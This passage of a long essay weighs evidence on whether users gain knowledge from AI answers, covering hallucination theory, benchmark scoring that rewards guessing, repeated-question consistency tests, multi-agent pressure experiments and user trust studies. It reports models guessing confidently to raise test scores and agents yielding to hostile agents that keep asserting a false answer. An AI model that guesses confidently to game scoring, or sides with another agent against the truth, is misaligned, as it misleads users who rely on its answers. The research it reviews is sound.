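Birthdays are hard to sort because they follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. To estimate how many are missing, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's idea that the share of items occurring exactly once in a random sample is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after the first stage of training. The number of facts that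 appear once indicates how many others the text left out. The model's errors are not necessarily about the facts that appear once.

This fits the contrast between well-known treaties and little-read articles, since models are seldom wrong about facts that many documents repeat, such as Einstein's birthday. Some errors have other causes. Over ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. The related model R1, which spells the word out before answering, counts letters reliably. Mistakes in the training text also cause errors.

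The result does not make hallucination inevitable. A program that looked up a fixed list of questions in a database and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be a poor model of ordinary text. The meaning of such a theorem also depends on its definition of an error. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in an earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, a fact is whatever the source documents support. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if it correctly guesses a date that Wikipedia omits, but not if it repeats one of Wikipedia's mistakes. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the training text is true.

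### Why guessing pays

The second part of the explanation concerns later training and the tests companies use to compare models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, the weak model, which gives 60 per cent to 1689, has an expected score of 0.6 points if it answers 1689 and zero if it declines. Even a blind guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average. Developers who tune a model for high scores will therefore teach it to guess.

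If a model guesses the birthdays of 365 strangers, about one guess will be right. A user who believes that answer is right only by luck, but a test would still count the answer as correct.

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and to deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is c, it can expect

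c × 1 − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, and nothing from declining. Multiplying by 1 − t shows that answering pays only if c(1 − t) > (1 − c)t, which simplifies to c > t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5, 3 points for 0.75 and 9 points for 0.9. With a threshold of 0.75, the weak model would lose 0.6 points on average by answering (0.6 − 0.4 × 3), so it should decline.

Such a penalty discourages the wildest guesses but leaves some luck. At a threshold of 0.9, a model with a 91 per cent chance of being right should still answer, so a reader who gets a true answer had a 9 per cent chance of getting a false one. The remedy also depends on the model being able to estimate c and acting on the stated rule. A model that is told about a penalty might decline more often without declining the right questions. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of stated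 scoring rules in open models, makes this distinction in its title.

AA-Omniscience, a prominent test of difficult factual questions from many fields, already penalises errors. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, it adds points for right answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and gives zero for declining, on a scale from −100 to 100. When the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, the best models scored only slightly above zero. Gemini 3 Pro Preview soon led with 13 points and answered 54 per cent of all questions correctly. Artificial Analysis now ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 67 points and 79 per cent of all questions answered correctly.

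If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, we can work out what a reader would have faced:

| | Right | Wrong | Neither | Right, of the answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 54% | 41% | 5% | 57% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 87% |

The newer model answers more questions correctly and declines more of the questions it would have got wrong. But it still gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right (12 of 21). The test also reports a "hallucination rate", which can mislead on its own because a model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question it cannot answer, even if there are many of them. In an earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 per cent.

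### Asking the same question again

An average score does not show whether a particular true answer was lucky. Suppose that a model is right 97 per cent of the time. If each try is independent of the others, the chance of ten right answers in a row is

0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

But if the model always fails on the same three questions in every hundred, then 97 per cent of the questions will get ten right answers. Repeating the questions therefore shows whether errors are independent or clustered, and so is a partial test of safety.

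Google researchers published a test of this kind, *Humanity's First Exam*, in November 2026 (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). It has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image but require the same skill. At least three of four people had to solve each original without tools. Eighteen models answered every prompt six times.

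Kelly and colleagues use the six runs to estimate the chance that four tries would all be right. If c of the six runs are right, the estimate is the number of ways to choose four of those c runs, divided by the number of ways to choose four of all six. One wrong run reduces the estimate to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the estimates for the four prompts in a family gives the chance that all sixteen tries are right.

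The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. When all sixteen tries had to succeed, they averaged 85.8 per cent, with a range from 80.5 to 92.4. Small differences between models on single tries became large ones on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter measure.

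GPT-6.2 Astra's errors cluster on the same prompts. It was right on 97.8 per cent of single tries. If its errors were independent, it would have got all four tries right on about 91.5 per cent of prompts (0.978⁴), but it did so on 97.5 per cent. It failed all four on 2.1 per cent, so its result varied between runs on only about 0.4 per cent. A reader who got a true answer would therefore almost certainly have got the same one from another run. But if the model repeats the same wrong answer each time, asking again catches few errors. Someone who keeps only its consistent answers would then be right 97.9 per cent of the time, against 97.8 per cent for someone who asks once.

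Other models vary more. Averaged over all eighteen models, about half of the shortfall on the stricter measure came from prompts that a model always failed, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

These figures do not apply directly to questions about treaties. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had failed, so the exam exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions. Visual mistakes account for 73 per cent of the wrong answers. On families without images, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 per cent on the strict measure. The exam also normally counts an answer that declines to commit as a failure, a practice that Kalai and colleagues criticise.

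### Asking a slightly different question

Rewording a prompt uncovers errors that repeating it misses. For each of the twelve best models on the exam, most of the four-prompt families with any failure (61 to 85 per cent, depending on the model) had failures on only one version, and the model solved the other three on all six runs. Failing one version therefore only weakly predicted failing the others. This suggests that the models usually had the required skill and failed because of some detail of one version.

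Asking a second model helps less than one might expect, because different models tend to fail on the same variant of a prompt. In one family of spatial reasoning prompts, fifteen of the eighteen models failed the same variant. Models failed that variant in 78 of 108 runs, while the other three variants together had 11 failed runs.

Some of the failures concern sensitivity more than safety. In 8 per cent of wrong answers, the model missed a detail the writers had changed and instead solved a familiar puzzle or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the textbook answer to a well-known riddle that had been changed to make that answer wrong. The model would have been right on the original riddle, but it would have given the same answer whether or not it was correct. People make this mistake too, as when three of four human testers named a real treaty in response to a question about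 an event that never happened.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, look instead at what a model can say about the surroundings of a fact. They collected 2,000 facts that do not change over time and wrote about eight related questions for each. For the Treaty of Nerchinsk, such questions might ask which rulers it bound and which border it drew. Their neighbour-consistency score is

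share of tries on which the main answer is right × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

where p₁ to pₘ are the shares of right answers to the m related questions. If a model always gives the right year, is always right on six of eight related questions and is right half the time on the other two, its score is about 0.84 (0.25 to the power of one eighth).

An isolated fact may be easier to dislodge than one that fits with others the model has learned. To test this, Xu and colleagues took facts that four open models got right on all 30 tries. They put misleading material before the question, such as messages from other agents that named the wrong person, or true statements about someone easily confused with the right one. With the agents' messages, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the third of facts with the highest scores and by 28.8 points on the third with the lowest. The other three models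 showed similar gaps of about ten points. The models had answered all of these questions with perfect consistency beforehand, so asking a few related questions can reveal a difference in stability that repeating the original question would not.

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how rewording a statement affects a model's internal representation of whether it is true. A model's internal state usually differs between true and false statements, and researchers can train a simple detector to pick up the difference. With ordinary sentences, the detectors for Llama 3.1 8B ranked a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one at least 96 per cent of the time. Haller and colleagues then added typos, translated the statements into French or Spanish, or put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. The detectors did worse the less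 a sentence resembled the text the model had learned to predict, even though the researchers retrained them on the altered sentences.

The decline also occurred on questions the model answered correctly, and it was steeper for some subjects, such as history, than for others, such as marketing. A correct answer about a treaty may therefore have weaker support inside the model than a reader would assume from the answer alone. But the model might still give the same answer when the detector fails, because the information might survive in a form the detector cannot pick up. The ten models are also older open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

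### Answers under pressure

In a pilot study by Xu and colleagues, misleading context reduced Qwen3's accuracy to 33.8 per cent on 995 questions that it had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. The effect was much smaller in their main tests, which used a single misleading item. There, the low-scoring third still kept about 71 per cent accuracy. Repeated runs vary only the random draw, so a model may give the same answer every time and still change it when the conversation changes.

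Even irrelevant nonsense can have this effect. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) placed 100 invented statements, such as that the city of Norminsk is in Jamoates, before asking 21 open models whether a real statement was true. The models often withdrew more than half of the truths they had accepted without the invented material. Statements from well-known fiction, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific, generally had a smaller effect.

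Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, studied pressure that builds up over a discussion. Ten agents running on the same model discussed a factual question for sixteen rounds. In some discussions, one or three of the agents kept asserting the same false answer. After every round, the researchers asked each of the other agents for its answer in a separate exchange hidden from the group. They tested six models on questions from three collections of facts, and chose questions for which the false answer hardly ever came up beforehand.

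Without a hostile agent, 0.6 per cent of the ordinary agents ended on the false answer. The share rose to 44.8 per cent with one hostile agent and 60.5 per cent with three. Being in a larger group gave ordinary agents little protection. An ordinary agent paired with one hostile agent ended on the false answer in 45.6 per cent of cases, against 39.3 per cent for agents in the larger group on the same questions, and the difference was not statistically significant. A reader who saw several agents converge on an answer would have little reason to treat their agreement as independent support.

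How much a model knew also did not predict how well it resisted the hostile agents. Two of the models each knew 85 per cent of the facts at the start, so a knowledge test would not have distinguished them, but one gave up 25 per cent of those facts and the other 80 per cent. The discussions would also have understated the damage, because with three hostile agents present, the other agents gave the false answer privately in 51.6 per cent of turns but endorsed it openly in only 19.7 per cent.

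How much this matters to the treaty user depends on how she asks. If she types one question into a fresh conversation, a world in which nine other agents have spent an hour pushing the wrong date is remote, so her answer may be safe even though the model would have given way in that world. If her chatbot reads web pages before it answers, a world in which it reads a page with the wrong date may be very close. Nozick's adherence condition is stricter about such cases, because it counts against a user both that she would have lost a true belief and that she would have gained a false one.

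### Stable and false

All these tests check whether answers change. Okutomi (2025), in *False Fixed Points*, warns against inferring that an answer is true because it never changes, since some errors may be stable, coherent and confident.

Okutomi added slight random noise to the lists of numbers into which three open models, of seven or eight billion parameters, convert their input text, and measured how far each model's final internal state moved. If confident errors were fragile, the state should have moved more for them than for confident correct answers. It moved 2.2 per cent more in Llama 3.1, 0.4 per cent more in Qwen2.5 and 6.1 per cent more in a small version of DeepSeek-R1. Okutomi had decided to treat differences within 10 per cent as negligible. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the differences in the first two models were within that limit, and the result for the third was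 inconclusive. This is modest evidence, because adding noise to the numbers is not the same as rewording the input, but it fits the clustered failures on Humanity's First Exam.

Repeating a question does not reveal errors that a model makes every time. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 90 are true and stable, 5 are false and stable, and 5 are false and change from run to run. A reader who discards every answer that changes keeps 95, of which 90, or about 94.7 per cent, are true. Asking another hundred times will not remove the remaining five errors. To remove them, she needs a source that does not make the same errors.

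Stable false answers do not count against safety as a condition on knowledge, because safety applies only to true beliefs and a false answer is not knowledge anyway. They do limit how much stability can serve as evidence, since a reader who observes only that an answer is stable cannot tell whether she has a safe belief or a persistent mistake.

### Right results with wrong explanations

A reader may look to the model's explanation instead. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) tested whether good results and correct explanations go together. In one task, a language model tried to speed up programs by giving hints to a compiler, the software that turns source code into machine instructions. In the other, it adjusted the settings for training a neural network. At each step the model gave a prediction and a reason for it, and Chacón Sartori compared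 these with the measurements.

| Task | Actions that improved the result | Explanations that matched the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler tuning | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting training settings | 60% | 90% |

In the compiler task, at least 31 per cent of the steps (72 − 41) must have worked even though the explanation failed. In one example, the model proposed a change that would let the processor find data in its cache (fast memory) more often. The program sped up by at most 1.3 per cent, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2 per cent. In the other task, the model correctly traced unstable training to a change of method, but its fix made the result worse.

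Chacón Sartori calls the compiler results "epistemic luck in action", but they may involve less luck than that. He proposes that the model picks up sound rules of thumb from its training text. If those rules work for most programs, the model's success is no accident, and a programmer who has seen them work may know that the next hint will probably help, without knowing why. She is in a worse position if she accepts the hint only because the explanation convinces her, since she then reaches a true conclusion from a false premise, like Smith with his coins. The results come from only two tasks, and the estimated difference between them is uncertain (61 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 33 to 91). They still show that a true answer with a plausible explanation may not be true for the reason given.

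### Whether confidence separates luck from knowledge

If each of a model's answers came with an accurate estimate of how likely it was to be right, readers could ignore the guesses. Researchers therefore measure whether models are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence are right.

Calibration alone is not enough, because a model's confidence must also rank right answers above wrong ones. The reader in the earlier example asked 900 common questions and 100 obscure ones, and 93.2 per cent of the answers were right. A model that attached "93.2 per cent" to every answer would be perfectly calibrated for her, but its confidence would not help her decide which answers to doubt. Confidence of 98 per cent on the common answers and 50 per cent on the obscure ones would be equally well calibrated and far more useful.

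Training affects calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce results from GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after the first stage of training, but less closely after later training on rewards. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) cites a similar account by Xie and colleagues, in which learning to match text tends to preserve calibration, while learning from rewards produces overconfidence.

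The newest evidence on whether models state higher confidence when they are correct is mixed. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* tested six frontier models on judging an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to correctness or higher for wrong answers. Average confidence varied greatly between models, so a high figure mainly indicated which model had answered. This is one narrow task, and a model might do better on questions that its training text covers.

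Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found that a model's confidence was a useful signal on a much harder task. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra chose 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50 per cent likely to settle, and gave a probability for each. An audit removed 13, and the model tried to settle the other 87. In a randomly chosen pair of one success and one failure, the success had the higher probability about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Such probabilities could help a mathematician decide which proof to check first, but they would be a weak reason to accept a proof without checking it.

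Hedged wording may also signal an error. On Humanity's First Exam, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39 per cent of the cases they failed, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. Kelly and colleagues did not label the correct answers for hedging, so we cannot tell from these figures whether hedging marks errors or is just a habit of some models.

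A model can decline to answer instead of reporting its confidence. Okutomi asked GPT-4.1 mini 532 yes-or-no questions with three instructions. One required an answer, one allowed the model to decline if a question was too vague, and one required it to check its uncertainty first.

| Instruction | Questions answered | Right, of all questions | Confident and wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
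| Must answer | 100% | 63.9% | 21.1% |
| May decline | 42.7% | 31.8% | 2.8% |
| Must check itself first | 57.1% | 38.5% | 6.4% |

Permission to decline removed most of the confident errors and also half of the right answers. An old method from exam marking gives a rough estimate of how many of those right answers were lucky. Blind guesses at yes-or-no questions are right as often as they are wrong, so if all the errors came from guessing, the number of lucky right answers would equal the number of wrong ones. With forced answers, 36.1 per cent were wrong, which leaves 27.8 per cent that were right without luck. With permission to decline, 10.9 per cent were wrong, which leaves 20.9 per cent. On this estimate, declining removed about 25 percentage points of lucky answers and about 7 of well-founded ones. The estimate probably overstates the amount of luck, since some errors are stable misconceptions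 rather than guesses.

Tests of confidence usually sort answers only into right and wrong, so high confidence in a lucky answer scores as well as high confidence in a well-founded one. To find out whether confidence separates the two, researchers would have to take only the true answers, measure how easily each could have been false, and compare that with the model's stated confidence. For now, low stated confidence from a model with a good record on similar questions is a reason to check the answer, but high confidence does not by itself rule out a guess.

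### Paraphrases and close worlds

Suppose a researcher tries ten wordings of the Nerchinsk question and the model gets nine right. This doesn't show that the user's belief is true in 90 per cent of close worlds, because the researcher took the wordings from a list, while close worlds start from this user at this moment and include whatever could easily have happened to her.

A wording that the model fails on matters a great deal to a user's belief if most people type it and she avoided it only because she had just read an unusual article, but it hardly matters if she would never have typed it. A list that gives each wording equal weight does not distinguish these cases.

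A set of paraphrases varies only the wording of a question, but other things could also have been different. She might have mentioned a wrong year earlier in the conversation, or the company might have sent her question to a cheaper model because its servers were busy. The variants in Humanity's First Exam differ from paraphrases because changing a name or a picture can change the right answer. They raise the same problem as the model that called every number of a certain form prime, which is whether mistakes about other questions count against the answer to this one.

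Even a complete list of close worlds would not settle how many errors are acceptable, since strong and weak safety set different limits. Safety also concerns what the reader would have believed, while the tests record only what the model would have answered. If the model had dated a treaty with the Russian tsars to 1989, she would have rejected the date and looked it up, so she would not have formed a false belief. If it had given 1698, she would probably have believed it. To count such cases, researchers would have to sample the questions people really ask, in the conversations where they ask them, and observe which answers they accept.

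## Experiments and surveys on people who use model answers

A user may gain no knowledge from a model's answer even when the answer could not easily have been false. She may ask the wrong question, overlook the answer or not believe it, or she may believe it only because she would have believed anything on the screen. Researchers have studied this by giving models to people and recording what they ask, check and conclude.

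### The Oxford study of medical self-assessment

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom, run between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. The doctors revised each scenario until they agreed which of five levels of care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

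Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a level of care and named the conditions behind the choice. Three groups each had a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 responses.

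The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 600 times per model. The table compares those results with how often each model mentioned a relevant condition in conversations with participants.

| Model | Right level of care, alone | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
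| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The participants did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5 per cent of responses named a relevant condition and fewer than 44.2 per cent chose the right level of care. The control group chose the right level of care about as often, but was significantly more likely to name a relevant condition, with 1.76 times the odds. If a third of the chatbot users' responses had named one, about 47 per cent of the control group's would have.

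Information went missing at two points. Models alone suggested a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time on average, but in conversation they did so only about 69 per cent of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 the user's first message left out information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The second loss came when participants wrote down their conclusions. Their final answers contained a relevant condition only about half as often as the conversations did.

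Small differences in wording sometimes changed the model's advice. Two users sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of the same case of brain haemorrhage. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care. If the second user believed this advice, her belief was true, but she could easily have typed the first user's message and received the wrong advice.

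The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the participants. The models received every detail of the case in writing, while participants had to decide what to mention. An answer also counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours longer answers, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The comparison with the control group doesn't have these problems. Because the researchers assigned people at random, it is good evidence that these chatbots did not improve people's judgments of such scenarios. But the participants were reading about invented patients rather than feeling ill themselves, and the models are now more than two years old. Bean and colleagues leave open whether stronger models would help real users more.

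Simulated participants would have hidden much of the problem. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, and its results for each scenario showed no relationship to those of real people.

### Equally many true beliefs

In the Oxford conversations, the models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34.0 per cent were correct. Participants discarded many of these suggestions, and 38.7 per cent of the conditions they finally listed were correct, which is not much better than if they had chosen from the suggestions at random.

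Suppose Vera and Nora each ask the same 100 questions of a model that answers 80 correctly. Both believe 60 of the true answers, but Vera also believes 15 of the 20 false ones, while Nora believes only 3. They have the same number of true beliefs, and a questionnaire about how much they trust the model might show little difference between them. But Vera accepts 75 per cent of the true answers and 75 per cent of the false ones, so whether she believes an answer has nothing to do with whether it is true. Perhaps she believes any answer longer than a paragraph. Nora accepts 75 per cent of the true answers but only 15 per cent of the false ones.

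Let h be the share of true answers that a user accepts and f the share of false ones. Then

odds that an accepted answer is true = odds that the model's answer is true × (h ÷ f)

The model's odds are 80 to 20, or 4. Vera's ratio h ÷ f is 1, so her odds are still 4 and 80 per cent of her beliefs are true, the same as the model's accuracy. Nora's ratio is 5, so her odds are 20 and about 95 per cent of her beliefs are true. Iizuka's formula for a reader who filters a chatbot's statements covers the case in which the reader recognises true and false statements equally well. If the Oxford participants took all their conditions from the chatbot, their ratio was only about 1.2.

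When a model could easily have given a false answer, Vera would have believed that answer just as readily, so her true beliefs depend on luck in what the model produced. Nora would probably have noticed the error. The ability to tell true answers from false ones matters less when the model could not easily have been wrong, just as someone with a good thermometer doesn't need to be able to spot false readings. A high ratio, like a high success rate, doesn't guarantee that any particular belief is safe.

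### What people infer from wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can tell right answers from wrong ones by reading a model's explanation. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice questions from academic subjects or trivia, and most participants lacked the expertise to answer the academic ones unaided. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they computed from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

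Steyvers and colleagues found that, in a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' own confidence was higher for the right one about 75 per cent of the time for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, and 78 per cent for a version of GPT-4o. People who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher probability only 59 or 60 per cent of the time, when chance would be 50 per cent. The researchers call this difference the discrimination gap. There was also a calibration gap, because people generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

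The researchers then varied the explanations. Participants became less confident in an answer when its explanation began with "I am not sure" and more confident when it began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also made them more confident in both right and wrong answers, but did not help them tell the two apart. With long explanations, they ranked a right answer above a wrong one 54 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent when they saw only the answer and a statement of confidence.

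Stated doubt helps only if it matches the model's actual confidence. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by reanalysing existing data, keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match. People's estimates were then better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, presumably because recognising that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the correct one. Even if the wording always matched the model's confidence, that confidence would be an imperfect guide to which answers are right. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), a model that used its confidence to cut its error rate from 25 to 5 per cent might have to withhold more than half of its valid answers.

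In a much larger experiment, people were even worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. Half of the versions contained serious mistakes, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or a starting dose five times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of correct answers at 3.78 on average and incorrect ones at 3.63.

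Some screenshots also had a label showing high or low confidence, which appeared on both correct and incorrect answers. Answers labeled high confidence scored 3.77 and those labeled low confidence scored 3.62, so an uninformative label changed people's ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct. When the researchers revealed which answers were correct, participants trusted the correct ones far more than the incorrect ones, so they cared about accuracy but could hardly detect it on their own. But each participant judged only one screenshot and had no practical need for the answer, so the experiment measured first impressions, not what a patient would do before taking a drug.

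Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that they interpreted "85% confidence" differently. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One participant thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

### Explanations that persuade

If a model's wording tells people little, its reasoning might tell them more. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked high-school graduates to judge answers to difficult entrance-exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each saw eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. Because half of the answers were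 wrong, we can work out from the published results how often each group accepted right and wrong answers:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | h ÷ f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 1.1 |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% | 1.2 |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% | 1.3 |
| Full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 1.4 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 1.4 |

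The one-sided argument made people accept more right answers but also more wrong ones. Only the arguments on both sides clearly reduced acceptance of wrong answers while raising acceptance of right ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this format helps people distinguish the two. The evidence for this is thin, since the full reasoning led to the same share of correct judgments as the arguments on both sides (60.4 per cent). With 25 people in each group, differences of a few points could also easily be due to chance.

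*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. With one interface, people followed 67.8 per cent of the correct advice and 56.2 per cent of the incorrect advice. With another, they followed 77.4 and 64.6 per cent. The second interface made people more trusting, but with both they were 1.2 times as likely to follow correct advice as incorrect advice. Over the whole experiment, people rejected about 28 per cent of the correct advice. Of the advice they followed, 78 per cent was correct, only three points more than if they had followed all of it.

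Users also need to accept correct answers as well as reject wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who saw an AI's explanations agreed with 84.2 per cent of its correct predictions but recovered from only 16.2 per cent of its incorrect ones. People who saw predicted probabilities instead of explanations recovered from 37.5 per cent, but the differences between types of support were not statistically significant.

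These experiments mostly use questions that participants cannot answer themselves, and people are probably better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones on subjects they know well. But when people can't judge an answer by reading it, they can only find out whether it is correct by checking it.

### Who checks

Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American users. Of these, 947 said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 said they never did and 14 said they always did. Those who checked mostly reported searching online or looking at the sources the chatbot gave.

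*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) compared several chatbots and found that users seldom looked at the references. They used ChatGPT's references most, but hovered over them only about 22 per cent of the time and clicked on them about 12 per cent of the time. They were still highly satisfied with the answers.

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six factual questions, showed them a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong, and used a browser extension to record which pages they opened. Eighty-two people consulted sources other than AI for every question, 63 for none, and 54 for some. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether people checked, but people who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere.

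Checking right and wrong answers equally often is not always a fault. Someone who checks every answer doesn't need to sense beforehand which ones are wrong, because the check can reveal it. Choosing which answers to check matters only for people who don't check them all.

In this experiment, however, people who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate. This may be because the researchers had taken the chatbot's wrong answers from common mistakes in search results, so a user who searched could find the same error again. For example, the chatbot named Asian elephants as the first animals other than primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, as many websites do, although bottlenose dolphins had done so five years earlier. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate, but they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted more of these tools than usual. The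 difference in accuracy may therefore be due to the kind of people who consulted these tools, rather than to the extra consultation.

Yazan and colleagues also found that people agreed more often with wrong answers when the chatbot's tone was warm, with emojis and phrases such as "Amazing question!". They emphasise that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance, so warmth may make people agree more whether the answer is right or wrong. The sample was also unusual because everyone in it had agreed to install tracking software.

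Citations may help people judge claims if they make checking easy. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a window with the steps and results behind a claim about data. People tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, with these citations than with no explanation. The ratings are not evidence of what people would go on to do. A review by Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, suggests that citations and explanations differ because sources make an answer easier to verify, while explanations may make it feel complete without making it easier to evaluate.

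Signs of uncertainty can discourage people from checking a model's answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw uncertain words highlighted. The highlighting made people agree with the model more often, and the scores for each step made them search the web and open links less. None of the three reliably made participants' own answers more accurate.

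General warnings that a chatbot can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed. This is unsurprising, since such a warning applies equally to true and false answers. The reviewers also point out that nearly all of these studies measure whether people rely on an answer, but few directly measure whether people doubted or checked it. So if a warning reduces reliance on false answers, we can't tell whether people found the errors or just became more suspicious of everything. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that records of real conversations show what users say next but little of what they privately believe or later decide. A user who stops typing may have accepted the answer or gone to look it up.

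### Surveys about knowledge itself

None of these experiments examined whether anyone involved had knowledge. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) surveyed 105 people on a related question, whether language models can know things. About half of the respondents were philosophers, and just over a third were computer scientists. Respondents also rated five definitions of knowledge.

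The most popular definition was Linda Zagzebski's, which says that knowledge is true belief that results from intellectual virtue, such as a motivation to find the truth. Sixty-two per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists agreed with it. Zagzebski designed it to exclude people who reach the truth by accident, so its popularity suggests that many respondents also think luck excludes knowledge. Forty-seven per cent of the philosophers and 57 per cent of the computer scientists still supported justified true belief, the definition that Gettier attacked. The two groups disagreed more about whether a true belief counts as knowledge if it fits with the person's other beliefs. About half of the computer scientists accepted this, and about half of the philosophers rejected it.

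The philosophers and computer scientists also disagreed about whether language models know things. Among the philosophers, 11 per cent said that the models of the time did and 54 per cent said that they did not. The computer scientists were almost evenly split, with 34 per cent saying yes and 31 per cent no. More people in both groups said that models could know things in theory, with 24 per cent of the philosophers and 55 per cent of the computer scientists saying so.

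The survey was small, and respondents had the models of 2024 in mind. Its definitions did not include reliability, safety or sensitivity. It also covered whether models know things, not whether their readers do. The cases of Stella and the thermometer suggest that these are separate questions.

There seems to be no published experiment on whether ordinary people would say that someone who believes a correct AI answer knows it. Researchers could easily design one in which they describe a user who reads "1689" in a model's answer and believes it, then ask participants whether she knows the date or only believes it. They could vary whether the model gives that year on every run or on six runs in ten, and whether she looks the date up.

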